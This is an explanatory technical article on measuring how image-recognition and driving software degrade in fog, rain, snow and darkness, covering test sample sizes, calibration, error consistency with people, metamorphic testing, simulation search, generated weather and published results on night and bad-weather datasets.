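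For video, Hendrycks and Dietterich measure the flip probability, the share of consecutive image pairs in a sequence whose top labels differ. A model that changes its answer three times over 31 images has a flip probability of 3 / 30, or 10 per cent. Frequent label changes make objects harder for software to track, but a model that gives the same wrong answer throughout gets the best possible score, zero, so flip probability must be reported with accuracy.

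### How many images a test needs

A test on *n* images estimates accuracy only to within a margin. For a measured accuracy *p*, the usual 95 per cent margin is

± 1.96 · √(p · (1 − p) / n)

The texture study used 160 silhouettes. A model that gets half of them right has a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.25 / 160), or about 8 percentage points either way.

The formula fails when a model makes no errors, because it gives a margin of zero. The tester can instead work out how high the miss rate could be without producing any misses in the test. A model that misses 1 per cent of pedestrians has about a 5 per cent chance (0.99^300) of missing none in 300 independent images, so a test with no misses in 300 images is still compatible with a miss rate of 1 per cent.

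| Images | Margin at 50 per cent accuracy | Highest miss rate compatible with no misses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ± 9.8 points | 3.0% |
| 160 | ± 7.7 points | 1.9% |
| 300 | ± 5.7 points | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | ± 3.1 points | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | ± 1.0 point | 0.03% |

Both columns assume that the images are independent, but video frames are not. Three hundred consecutive frames may show one pedestrian crossing one road. A common correction divides the number of frames by 1 + (m − 1) · ρ, where *m* is the number of frames per scene and ρ is the correlation between results from the same scene. If 300 frames come from ten scenes of 30 frames each and ρ is 0.5, they are equivalent to 300 / (1 + 29 × 0.5), or about 19 independent images. Having no misses on 19 images is compatible with a miss rate of around 14 per cent.

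Comparisons are more precise if both conditions use the same images. Suppose blurring 1,000 images turns 60 right answers wrong and 20 wrong answers right, so that accuracy falls from 80 to 76 per cent. Treating the two results as separate samples gives a margin of error of ±3.6 points on the 4-point loss. Counting only the answers that changed reduces it to ±1.7 points, because the difficulty of the individual images cancels out. Li and colleagues used 4,368 images for each type and severity of degradation so that a 3-point difference between two models would be statistically significant.

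When a measure has no simple formula for its confidence interval, testers can use the bootstrap. They draw *n* images at random from the test set, allowing repeats, recalculate the measure, and do this a thousand times or more. The range that holds the middle 95 per cent of the results is the 95 per cent confidence interval. For video, testers can draw whole scenes instead of single frames.

### Whether the model knows that it cannot see

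A model that fails in fog is less dangerous if its confidence falls along with its accuracy, because other software or a driver can then take over. Calibration is the match between the two. Among answers with a confidence of 0.8, a well-calibrated model gets 80 per cent right. The expected calibration error sorts the answers into groups by confidence, usually ten, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the group) · |accuracy of the group − average confidence of the group|

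Suppose a model gives 100 answers. On 60 of them its average confidence is 0.95 and it gets 54 right, an accuracy of 0.90. On the other 40 its average confidence is 0.75 and it gets 20 right, an accuracy of 0.50. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.05 and 0.25, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 0.13.

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 60 per cent of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 has an ECE of zero. Testers therefore also measure the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. This model's AUROC is 0.5, which is chance level.

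Some interfaces return the model's internal probabilities. With others, the tester can only ask the model how confident it is. Fauzan and Surya measured confidence both ways. In their thickest fog, four of the five models answered no better than chance on the boxed objects. Their internal confidence still averaged 0.68 to 0.84, and their stated confidence averaged 0.61 to 1.00. An accuracy of 0.25 with an average internal confidence of 0.68 implies an ECE of at least 0.43. The fifth model was under-confident even on clear pictures, but its internal confidence followed its accuracy.

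When Fauzan and Surya gave the same models the option "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide", the models began choosing it more often slightly before their accuracy collapsed as visibility worsened. When the option read "I don't know" instead, one model's abstentions lagged behind its errors. Without such an option, a test measures forced guesses. Because the wording can affect when models abstain, tests that include the option need to quote it exactly.

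### Whether the model fails on the same images as people

Two observers with the same accuracy can fail on entirely different images. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measure this with error consistency. It counts two observers as agreeing on an image if both are right or both are wrong, and compares that agreement with what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

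Suppose a person names 90 per cent of the images correctly, a model 60 per cent, and they agree on 70 per cent. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 0.9 × 0.6, or 54 per cent, and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.4, or 4 per cent. The expected agreement is thus 58 per cent, and

κ = (0.70 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.12 / 0.42 ≈ 0.29

A κ of 1 means errors on exactly the same images, 0 means no more overlap than chance, and negative values mean less. The value of 0.29 is the highest possible for these two observers, though it looks low on this scale. Their accuracies differ by 30 points, so one must be right where the other is wrong on at least 30 per cent of the images. Agreement on the other 70 per cent means that the model failed on every image that the person failed on. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) stress this limit in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, and many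 published comparisons have involved observers with very different accuracies. They show that when the accuracies are equal, κ is the share of answers that one observer would have to copy from the other, answering independently the rest of the time, to produce the same overlap.

Error consistency matters for a driver who supervises a car. In the example, the person and the model fail together on 10 per cent of the images. If their errors were independent, they would fail together on only 4 per cent, so the supervisor would catch more of the model's mistakes. A low κ is therefore better for supervision, although researchers who want models to see as people do regard it as a failing. A second classifier may be a poor backup for the first if the two make the same errors. Geirhos and colleagues found that on silhouettes, edge drawings and cue-conflict images, convolutional networks shared errors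 with one another even more than people did. On edge drawings, the networks' error consistency with people was close to zero.

κ is a noisy measure. On 160 images, two observers with accuracies of 90 and 60 per cent and unrelated errors would produce values of κ between about −0.11 and 0.11. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95 per cent interval was about 0.2 wide even with 400 images, and wider when the accuracies were near 0 or 100 per cent. They recommend at least 1,000 images per observer, at a severity that leaves accuracy near 75 per cent. When they recalculated a well-known comparison of 52 models with people, the gap between people and models remained, but the intervals of models ranked next to each other overlapped.

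### Turning human performance into a requirement

A curve shows how much a model's performance drops, but someone approving a system also needs to know how large a drop is acceptable. One option is to require the model to do what people can do. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to set a pass mark for recognising cars.

The severity scale describes the picture instead of the software's settings, because the same setting can help one picture and ruin another. For example, brightening makes a car easier to see in a dark photograph but washes out a pale one. The scale uses an established measure of picture quality, visual information fidelity, which estimates how much of the original's visual information survives. The visual change is 1 minus that value, or zero if people could not notice the change or if it improved the picture.

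About 2,000 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk then decided whether each picture showed a car. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, as in the generalisation study. Hu and colleagues used eight degradations, with 1,000 pairs of original and degraded pictures for each, and five people judged every picture. Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph, so no one could recognise a degraded car from memory. Qualification tests and sanity checks filtered out people who had misunderstood the task or were clicking at random.

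Sorting the pictures by visual change showed that people's accuracy fell significantly below their accuracy on the originals at 0.98 for defocus blur, 0.84 for frost, 0.77 for contrast and 0.48 for colour changes. Hu and colleagues derive two requirements from such limits. Within the tolerated range, the model's accuracy must be no lower than on the originals, and its labels must stay the same as often as they do under barely visible changes. A tester can check the second requirement without knowing the right labels. Under JPEG compression, one classifier came second of seven for preserving its accuracy but last for keeping the same labels.

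A model passes only if the tester can be 95 per cent confident that it loses nothing:

estimated loss + 1.645 · standard deviation of the estimate ≤ 0

Under Gaussian noise, ResNet-50 lost an estimated 0.45 points of accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.61, so the left side is 0.45 + 1.00, or 1.45 points, and the model failed. Hu and colleagues tested 13 classifiers, and none passed. These failures are weaker evidence against the classifiers than they appear, because even a model with a true loss of zero would pass only one time in 20, when its estimate happened to come out well below zero. Stating a tolerance in advance would make the rule more useful. With a tolerance of 1.5 points, ResNet-50 would have passed.

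The human limits also depend on the images and the task. For frost, the limit was 0.84 on ImageNet photographs and 0.61 on the tiny pictures of CIFAR-10, another standard collection. Deciding whether a picture contains a car is also easy, with a 50 per cent chance of guessing right, which helps to explain why people tolerated nearly any amount of blur. Finding the limits for spotting a cyclist in drizzle would require a separate experiment with pictures from the roads in question.

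The viewing conditions also affect the pass mark. Li and colleagues gave their 19 participants 2.5 seconds per image, twelve times as long as Hu and colleagues did, and paid bonuses for good results. Burgert and colleagues offered a "not clear" button and inserted attention checks every 100 images. A pass mark based on a brief glimpse is lenient, since a driver can usually look for longer.

People and models should also face the same task. Borowski and Funke (2020), writing in The Gradient, describe an experiment in which researchers cropped photographs step by step until people suddenly failed to recognise the object. Models showed a much smaller sudden drop on the same crops, and the researchers concluded that machines see differently. But the crops had been chosen to match the limit of what people could recognise. When Borowski and Funke's team searched for crops at the limit of what a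 network could recognise, the network's drop was about as large as people's.

### What goes wrong in graded tests

Resizing weakens blur before the image reaches the model, as with ResNet-50, and the effect is stronger for larger images. If software shrinks a road image from 1,600 pixels wide to 448, a blur with a σ of 4 pixels becomes one with a σ of 1.1. Shrinking also averages away noise in a simulated night scene. But rescaling can also lower accuracy. In tests by Saxena and colleagues, enlarging and bending images caused the largest losses, up to 34 points, so a tester who rescales images before sending them may cause a failure that the tester then attributes to fog.

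Commercial interfaces don't show this step. Erol notes that some vision-language models cut a large picture into tiles at several scales, which may partly make up for blur, while others resize every picture to one fixed size. A tester can estimate how much detail survives by sending pictures of increasingly fine stripes and asking whether the stripes are vertical or horizontal. The stripe width at which the answers become guesses is the finest detail that the service, including its model, can use. File formats can also degrade pictures. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the ImageNet-C pictures as lightly compressed JPEGs, so each noisy picture also has slight compression errors.

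Hand-picked images distort the measured loss in ways that depend on who picked them. Burgert and colleagues mostly chose the photographs that a ResNet-50 had labelled most confidently. These photographs are far from the point where that network would change its label, so a similar network's loss will probably be smaller on them than on ordinary photographs.

Faulty silhouettes limit the accuracy a model can reach. Suppose a tester inspects a random sample of 200 silhouettes and finds that 60 no longer show the labelled object. About 30 per cent of the whole set is then faulty, give or take 6 points. If the model scores 35 per cent overall and fails on all the faulty silhouettes, its accuracy on the rest is about 0.35 / 0.70, or 50 per cent.

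Refusals are hard to score because they are neither right nor wrong. *JMed48k* (2026), which presents a set of Japanese medical licensing questions, compares three ways of scoring them. Suppose a model sees 100 foggy pictures, refuses 30 and gets 56 of the other 70 right. If refusals count as errors, its accuracy is 56 per cent. If the tester leaves them out, it is 80 per cent. The tester can also force the model to guess on a sample of the refused pictures and apply its accuracy on that sample to all 30. If it gets 40 per cent of the sample right, its score is (56 + 0.4 × 30) / 100, or 68 per cent.

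How a benchmark scores refusals can change how models rank, because models differ widely in how often they refuse. When *OneScene-Bench* (2026) asked questions without supplying any picture, Gemma-4-31B refused 293 of 300 questions about spatial reasoning but only 21 of 700 about counting. Three other models never refused. Counting refusals as errors would rank Gemma last on the spatial questions, even though refusing is the most sensible response when there is no picture. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) separates refusals that cite missing visual evidence from other kinds. It also flags answers that both refuse and guess, which a simple search for "cannot" would misclassify.

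| Problem | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Resizing undoes the degradation | Accuracy barely falls with severity on large images, but does on small copies | Degrade at the model's input size, or state blur as a share of the image width |
| Hand-picked images | Clean accuracy near 100 per cent, or a selection rule that mentions a model | Fix the rule before testing and keep the images that the model gets wrong when clean |
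| Faulty cut-outs | People also fail on the silhouettes | Inspect a random sample and report the share that still shows the object |
| Hidden preprocessing | The same picture gets different answers at different sizes or in different file formats | Send clean images through the same steps, repeat some queries, and record the date and model version |
| Refusals scored as errors | The loss shrinks sharply when the tester leaves refusals out | Report the refusal rate beside the accuracy, with and without refusals |

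## Finding unknown failures without labelled images

Road footage is much cheaper to record than to label, so most of it is unlabelled. A tester can still use it to find failures by checking whether detection results are consistent. Light fog should not make a nearby pedestrian disappear from the results, two detectors should find the same cars, and a cyclist should not vanish for one video frame and then return. If one of these expectations fails, at least one result is probably wrong, but the check does not show which. It also misses any error that the results share.

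### Metamorphic testing

Software engineers call the lack of a known right answer the oracle problem. Metamorphic testing gets round it with a metamorphic relation, a rule for how the output should change, or stay the same, when the tester changes the input in a known way. Someone who doesn't know the sine of 0.3 can still check that a program returns the same number with the opposite sign for −0.3. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepRoad*, give the general form, which in simpler notation is

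p(f(x)) = g(p(x)) for every input x

where p is the program, f is the change to the input and g is the expected change to the output. If the output should stay the same, g does nothing.

A test with light fog could run as follows:

1. Give the system a clear daytime frame and record its output, for example a pedestrian 25 metres away and a steering angle of 2 degrees to the left.
2. Add fog with a visibility distance of 500 metres, using the fog formula. The pedestrian keeps 86 per cent of the original contrast.
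3. Run the system on the foggy copy with the same settings.
4. Check that the output still includes a pedestrian in about the same place, and that the steering angle has changed by no more than a set tolerance.
5. Record an alarm if either check fails, and repeat with the other frames.
6. Inspect a random sample of the alarms by hand.

Step 1 uses the system's own output to identify the pedestrian, so the test cannot reveal a pedestrian the system missed in clear weather too. Some useful relations allow a change in only one direction. For instance, a car may slow down when the tester adds fog, but it should not speed up.

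### Two tests of steering networks

*DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) tested three neural networks that had ranked highly in a driving challenge held by Udacity, an online-course company. Each network turned camera images into a steering angle. The paper's tool shifted, scaled, sheared, rotated and blurred the images, changed their brightness and contrast, and added fog and rain with photo-editing filters.

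To combine these changes, the tool used neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a threshold. It kept a new image if the image activated neurons that earlier ones had not. An outside tester cannot copy this search, because it requires access to the network's interior. The pass rule needs only outputs and a human steering angle for each image:

(human angle − network's angle on the changed image)² ≤ λ · MSE

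MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original images, and λ sets the tolerance. The rule is black-box but needs labels, which are easy to collect in this case because a car can log its driver's steering.

At λ = 5, the tool reported 6,339 errors, of which 4,448 were in fog, 741 in rain, 820 from the guided search and 330 from single simple changes. One network, Rambo, made 4,112 of the fog errors. The totals depend heavily on λ, with errors in rain falling from 6,133 at λ = 1 to 63 at λ = 10. The networks' angles run from −1 to 1, where 1 stands for 25 degrees. If the reported MSE of about 0.06 is on that scale, λ = 5 allows an error of √0.3 × 25, or about 14 degrees.

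Tian and colleagues checked the reported errors and judged 130 of them, about 2 per cent, to be false alarms. They were checking whether the steering was safe, not whether the fog looked real. Zhang and colleagues object that it did not look real, because the filter dimmed the image and mixed in a smoke-like pattern, and that the rain was a set of lines drawn over a sharp picture. If the images are unrealistic, it is hard to tell whether an error is the fault of the network or the test.

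For single changes, the tool applied a further filter, counting errors only for changes that left the network's average error close to its original value. This sensibly excludes large rotations, which alter the correct steering angle, but it would also exclude a blur that ruined the network's steering on every image.

Zhang and colleagues generated snow and rain images with a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. They trained it on clear highway frames and 1,000 frames each of heavy snow and hard rain from YouTube videos, then used it to add snow or rain to clear Udacity footage. Their test needs no labels because it only compares a driving network's steering angle on the clear frame with its angle on the converted one. The table shows how many frames had angles that differed by more than 10 or 40 degrees.

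| Network | Snow, over 10° | Snow, over 40° | Rain, over 10° | Rain, over 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 11,635 | 10,239 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Chauffeur | 4,839 | 653 | 710 | 71 |
| Rwightman | 334 | 14 | 656 | 0 |

Autumn's count in rain is the same at both bounds, so it had no moderate errors. That looks more like a breakdown of the whole pipeline than a difficulty with rain. Autumn works from the apparent motion between successive images. The generator converted each image separately, and the resulting flicker may have been picked up as motion. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that Autumn did badly because it keeps no memory of earlier images.

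Rwightman was the most consistent of the three, although it had ranked below the other two in the challenge. Consistency does not show that a network steers correctly, because one that always steered straight ahead would be even more consistent.

### A test of production software

Researchers have also applied the method to Apollo, the driving software that Baidu uses in its own vehicles. They tested the first three of the five processing steps that Apollo uses to find obstacles with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. The relation they checked was that a few stray laser points outside the road area, such as airborne particles might cause, must not make an obstacle on the road disappear.

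They took 1,000 recorded lidar frames, most with more than 100,000 points, and added 10, 100 or 1,000 random points to each. The number of detected obstacles fell in 2.7, 12.1 and 33.5 per cent of frames respectively. In one frame, the system stopped detecting a pedestrian after only 10 points were added. They reported the fault in March 2018, and Baidu's team confirmed it nine days later.

Counting obstacles is a rough check. If the system misses one car and detects another that isn't there, the count stays the same and the failure goes unnoticed. An obstacle that disappears may have been a false detection, so its loss isn't always a failure. The test also stopped before the tracking step, which might have made up for an obstacle missed in a single frame.

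### Tolerances and false alarms

A steering tolerance needs a lower and an upper limit. To set the lower limit, the tester changes the image in ways that should not affect steering, such as shifting it by one pixel or saving it in another file format, and measures how much the steering angle varies. The limit could be the 99th percentile of this variation, since a smaller tolerance would mostly catch jitter.

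The upper limit depends on the road. If a steering error of δ at the front wheels lasts for t seconds, a car with wheelbase L travelling at speed v drifts sideways by about

drift = v² · t² · tan δ / 2L

At 72 km/h (20 metres per second), a steering error of 1 degree moves a car with a 2.8-metre wheelbase 1.2 metres sideways in one second. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane has 0.9 metres to spare on each side, so the largest error that keeps it in the lane for that second is about 0.7 degrees. At 36 km/h, the limit is 2.9 degrees.

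A steering wheel turns roughly 15 times as far as the front wheels, so 0.7 degrees at the front wheels is about 11 degrees at the steering wheel. The strictest bound in *DeepRoad*, 10 degrees, would suit steering-wheel angles at this speed but would be far too loose for front-wheel angles. Because the drift builds up over time, the tester should average the difference over about a second rather than raise an alarm for a single frame.

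For object detection, the main source of false alarms is fog so thick that the right answer changes. A pedestrian at the visibility distance is almost invisible, so a detector that no longer reports the person may be behaving reasonably. One remedy is to count only objects that keep at least half their contrast. By the fog formula, these are objects closer than 0.23 times the visibility distance, which is 116 metres when visibility is 500 metres but only 23 metres when it is 100 metres. The cut-off of one half is a judgement call, and an experiment with human viewers would give a better one.

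Snow can make roads slippery, which may call for different steering even if the driver can see perfectly well. Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024) therefore left snowfall out of the weather conditions they tested in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*.

As the system improves, a larger share of alarms are false. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) cites a study by Riccio and Tonella in which artificial images that caused errors were more often invalid when the system was better. Suppose 2 per cent of the altered images are ruined and always cause an alarm. If the system fails on 20 per cent of the valid images, about 9 per cent of the alarms are false, but if it fails on only 0.5 per cent, about 80 per cent are false.

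The tester therefore has to check a sample of the alarms by hand, and should draw it at random instead of picking the most dramatic cases. Two people should separately decide whether each altered image could be a real photograph and whether the object is still visible, and only then look at the system's answer and judge it. If they confirm 70 out of 100 sampled alarms from a total of 2,000, about 1,400 of the alarms are real failures, give or take 180. Consecutive frames of the same event should count as one alarm. A second sample, from the pairs that raised no alarm, shows how often the system gave the same wrong answer twice.

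People also sometimes disagree about whether the road has the same shape in two images. In a study by Baresi and colleagues, at least two thirds of participants gave the same answer for only 87 of 108 pairs.

### Disagreement and flicker

A person can run two recognition models on the same unaltered footage and look only at the frames on which the models disagree. DeepXplore, a tool that Tian and colleagues discuss, searches for such disagreements by looking inside the networks, but comparing outputs doesn't require access to the networks' internals.

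Comparing two detectors reveals fewer failures the more their errors overlap. Suppose each detector misses 10 per cent of pedestrians. If their errors are unrelated, they disagree on 18 per cent of pedestrians and both miss only 1 per cent. If their error consistency (κ) is 0.5, they disagree on 9 per cent and both miss 5.5 per cent, so the comparison does not reveal more than half of each detector's misses. Fog and darkness hide the same people from every camera, so errors probably overlap most in these conditions, where finding failures matters most.

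A different kind of sensor is a better check on the camera. Radar loses little of its signal in fog, and *FogDrive* adds fog to its camera and lidar data but leaves its radar data unchanged. However, pedestrians reflect radar weakly, so a missing radar echo does not prove that the road is empty.

Video makes it possible to check a detector by comparing its own results across frames. If it reports a cyclist in one frame and in the frame after next, but not in between, it almost certainly missed the cyclist in the middle frame. This check finds only intermittent errors, so it would not catch a drop on the lens that hides the cyclist for two seconds.

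A later frame can also serve as the label for an earlier one. If the detector finds a person standing at the kerb 30 metres ahead, that person was probably already there when the car was 80 metres away. A tester can trace each detected object back through the recording, measure the distance at which the system first reported it, and compare foggy days with clear ones. The method leaves out objects the system never detected, and it wrongly counts people who had just stepped out from behind a parked car as late detections.

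### Searching in simulation

A simulator tracks the position of every pedestrian, so it can detect collisions without labelled images. The difficulty is the number of possible scenes. Five properties with ten values each give 100,000 combinations. These properties could be visibility distance, the pedestrian's speed, clothing brightness, the car's speed and the sun's height. Testing every combination at 30 seconds per run would take about 833 hours.

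Automated search reduces the number of scenes to test. It runs a few dozen random scenes, scores each by how close the car came to the pedestrian, keeps the worst, changes them slightly and repeats. Forty scenes over 25 rounds take 1,000 runs, or a little over eight hours. The score has to be graded because a "crash" or "no crash" result can't guide the search until it has found a crash. Tian and colleagues describe an early black-box example from 2016, in which Ben Abdessalem and colleagues searched for critical scenes to test a system that warns drivers about pedestrians.

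Without constraints, such a search drifts towards impossible scenes, such as a pedestrian appearing one metre in front of a car travelling at full speed. A penalty for severity directs it towards the mildest conditions in which the car fails. As another safeguard, Han and Zhou used metamorphic relations to separate genuine faults from false positives among generated scenes in *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025). For example, if the car still hits the pedestrian when the tester makes the scene slightly easier, the car is more likely to be at fault.

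Search results don't give a failure rate. If 300 of 1,000 runs end in a crash, that share reflects how strongly the search was directed towards crashes and doesn't show how often the car would crash on the road.

A search is also limited to the weather that the simulator can draw. Baresi and colleagues added more conditions using diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. They kept the simulator's physics but altered the car's camera images to show, for example, night or a dust storm. In 108 runs with four lane-keeping systems, they recorded 600 failures, 20 times as many as with the simulator's own conditions.

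### Grouping the errors

A list of alarms becomes useful when the tester finds out what they have in common. The simplest way is to record the time of day, weather, speed and object distance for every test and compare alarm rates across these conditions. Suppose 20,000 pairs produce 600 alarms, or 3 per cent, and 500 of those pairs come from wet roads at night. At the average rate, these 500 would produce 15 alarms. If they produce 60, wet nights are a likely weak point.

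With 200 such groups, about ten will stand out at the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance. The tester should therefore look for weak groups in one half of the recorded drives and confirm them in the other half. Splitting by frame would not work because neighbouring frames would end up in both halves.

If nobody recorded these details, software can group the images by appearance. CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, turns each image into a list of numbers, and similar images have similar lists. A person still has to look at each group and work out what its images share.

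Baresi and colleagues divided the track into 40 sectors and found failures in at most 17.5 per cent of them under the simulator's own conditions, but in up to 87.5 per cent under generated ones. Failures in only a few sectors suggest a difficult bend, whereas failures almost everywhere suggest that the new appearance is the cause.

### Generated weather as evidence

Driving companies now generate whole scenes. Waymo (2026) describes a model that produces matching camera and lidar data for rare conditions, including snow on the Golden Gate Bridge and a flooded street. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes a model that generates video for Xiaomi's driving software and responds to the software's actions in the video it generates next. The British company Wayve claims that tests with its GAIA-3 model closely match real driving results, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. Whether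 such tests count as evidence depends on what the scene contains, how it looks and what results it produces.

The generator must not add or remove anything important. To check this, Baresi and colleagues used a second network to mark the road in the original and repainted images, and rejected a repainted image if the two roads did not match closely enough. They report that 3 per cent of images (3 of the 87 on which people agreed) were invalid but passed the check. However, people considered only 23 images invalid, so the check missed 13 per cent of the invalid ones. It also compared only the road, so it would not have detected a missing pedestrian.

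Ning, Wang and colleagues (*RealWeather*, 2026) trained a model that changes the weather in driving videos and rewarded it for keeping lane markings, vehicles and pedestrians in place. They calculated this reward without asking the model to change the weather, because bad weather makes these objects harder to detect. The reward therefore does not directly measure whether a pedestrian is still in the video after the model adds heavy rain.

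It is easier to judge whether synthetic weather and darkness look real. In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026) added fog, rain, snow and night to 40 clear-day photographs, using two conventional image libraries and four generative models. Three vision-language models accepted images from the best generative model as realistic about 3.6 times as often as those from the best library. Fog was the easiest condition to imitate, and night remained difficult.

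The study also reports that the leading generators matched or beat real bad-weather photographs in most conditions. That comparison is uneven because the judges saw each generated image beside its original and also checked that the scene was unchanged, but saw each real photograph on its own. No people took part, and Ruck and colleagues did not test whether a generator can produce a requested amount of fog.

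Poor realism can make a test look more productive. Of the three methods Baresi and colleagues compared, the one people found least realistic exposed the most failures, so the number of failures found is a bad way to choose a generator.

A video model can also produce realistic footage without reliably following driving commands. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) compares two openly available models, Vista and Epona. Vista's videos were closer to real footage on the standard measure, with a distance of 151 against 159 for Epona. But Vista carried out the commanded manoeuvre in 33 per cent of clips, compared with 54 per cent for Epona and 12.5 per cent expected by chance. On average, Vista stayed within 1.8 metres of the commanded path for 1.6 seconds, and Epona for 3.2 seconds.

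Neither model could reliably simulate the whole emergency stop from 100 km/h in the earlier fog example, which takes about 6 seconds. The companies' own models may do better, but a convincing video does not show that they do.

Oefinger and colleagues propose that results from a generated world should count as evidence only if they predict real results, within conditions the developer has declared in advance. The most direct check is to run the same driving system in matching generated and real scenes. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* describes a study that did this with a conventional simulator, comparing steering angle, sideways error and acceleration between simulated and real drives. Fog, rain and darkness need to be checked separately, since a generator may be accurate for one and poor for another.

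## Results on bad-weather and night driving data

In real recordings, darkness reduces the accuracy of camera-based driving software more than fog, rain or snow does. Published losses at night range from about a quarter of the software's score to nearly all of it. Much of this variation comes from how researchers chose and labelled the images, so a result is hard to interpret without knowing how the test was set up.

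Mean average precision (mAP) is a score from 0 to 1 for object detectors, averaged over object classes. It is high only if the detector finds most of the objects and raises few false alarms. Mean intersection-over-union (mIoU) is a score for models that label every pixel. For each class, it is the number of pixels that both the model and the annotators gave that label, divided by the number that at least one of them did, and these values are then averaged over the classes.

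Detection tests on 2D images often count a box as correct if its intersection-over-union with the true box exceeds 0.5. The same position error lowers this score more for small objects. If a detector places its box 4 pixels too far to the left, a car 60 pixels wide still scores 56 / 64, or 0.88, but a distant pedestrian 10 pixels wide scores 6 / 14, or 0.43, and counts as missed.

### Real fog, rain, snow and darkness

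For *ACDC*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) drove around Switzerland and collected 4,006 pictures, about 1,000 each of fog, rain, snow and night. They kept only the stretches where the condition was intense and never mixed two conditions, so the collection has no foggy nights. They also drove each route on a clear day, which helped the annotators label what fog or darkness had hidden.

HRNet, a leading pixel-labelling network of the time, had an mIoU of 80.4 per cent on Cityscapes, the collection of clear daytime pictures it was trained on, but only 20.6 per cent on ACDC's night pictures. When Sakaridis and colleagues trained the same design on ACDC instead, its night score rose to 65.3 per cent, though night remained the hardest condition. The dark pictures therefore still held much of the information, and the first network probably failed mainly because its training pictures looked so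 different. Clear-weather accuracy was also a poor predictor of which networks would do well on ACDC. HRNet came fourth on ACDC among five networks trained only on Cityscapes, but first among the four that the researchers trained on ACDC.

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five object detectors on 12,424 clear daytime pictures from BDD100K and tested them on ACDC. The detectors lost 50 to 63 per cent of their clear-weather mAP at night, 19 to 35 per cent in rain, 16 to 24 per cent in snow and at most 3 per cent in fog. YOLO11m was the most accurate on clear pictures. Scores in the table are out of 100.

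| Model and training pictures | Clear day | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRNet, clear Cityscapes (mIoU) | 80 | 38 | 45 | 35 | 21 |
| HRNet, ACDC (mIoU) | not tested | 75 | 78 | 76 | 65 |
| YOLO11m, clear BDD100K (mAP) | 68 | 69 | 52 | 52 | 32 |

YOLO11m did slightly better in fog than on clear days, but fog is unlikely to be the reason. The fog pictures come from ACDC and the clear ones from the BDD100K test set, which has different roads and cameras. The BDD100K pictures contain about 11 labelled cars each, while the ACDC pictures contain four or five, so the clear scenes were more crowded and probably harder. A fair baseline would use clear pictures of the Swiss roads in ACDC.

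The labels may also hide some of the loss. Annotators could use a clear-day photograph to locate the kerb and the buildings, but for pedestrians and other moving objects they had only the foggy video. A person who stayed invisible throughout the recording would get no label, so the detector could not lose points for missing that person.

The ACDC labels also do not include a visibility distance. In fog with a visibility distance of 100 metres, a car 20 metres ahead keeps 55 per cent of its contrast, so a detector tested mostly on near objects can perform almost as well as in clear weather, even in fog that would hide a pedestrian at the stopping distance. The rain figures need extra care because Mahin and colleagues count 1,661 rainy ACDC pictures, although the collection had only 1,000 rainy pictures when it appeared in 2021.

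### Which objects the detectors lose

Detection seems to worsen most for buses and trucks, and Mahin and colleagues conclude that buses are the most sensitive class. The table gives the percentage of clear-weather average precision that YOLO11m lost for each class.

| Object | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | Number labelled in the night pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1 | 6 | 0 | 22 | 2,000 |
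| Person | 10 | 24 | 10 | 35 | 829 |
| Bus | 0 | 52 | 58 | 78 | 57 |
| Truck | 0 | 21 | 38 | 91 | 22 |

The last column weakens the conclusion. All three YOLO detectors found 5 of the 22 trucks at night, and replacing a few of those trucks with others could have changed the result a lot. Because mAP gives each class equal weight, the 22 trucks count as much as the 2,000 cars. Counting only cars and people, the night loss of YOLO11m shrinks from 54 to 27 per cent.

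Among the classes with enough examples, detection fails for people before it fails for cars. YOLO11m found 55 per cent of the labelled people on clear days, 45 per cent in fog, 42 per cent in rain and 36 per cent at night. Darkness made it miss more people but barely changed the accuracy of its "person" boxes, of which 75 per cent were correct on clear days and 74 per cent at night.

The YOLO detectors kept an expected calibration error below 0.03 in every condition, which Mahin and colleagues take as evidence that the confidence scores are reliable. But their formula covers only the boxes a detector reports, so a pedestrian for whom the detector reports no box does not affect the calibration error.

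An object's size and distance matter most in fog. Sakaridis and colleagues trained a separate copy of one pixel-labelling network on each condition. Its score for people was 53.5 in fog, 67.4 at night, 70.8 in rain and 78.2 in snow, while its score for cars stayed between 83.8 and 90.4. They suggest that distant people are hard to recognise in fog because they lose contrast and also cover few pixels, which the fog formula predicts too. Night is the worst condition on average, but once networks have been trained on each condition, people can be harder to recognise in fog.

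None of these studies reports results by what people were wearing. The photon arithmetic implies that a dark coat should disappear sooner than a pale one on an unlit road, but the scores don't show whether it does or by how much.

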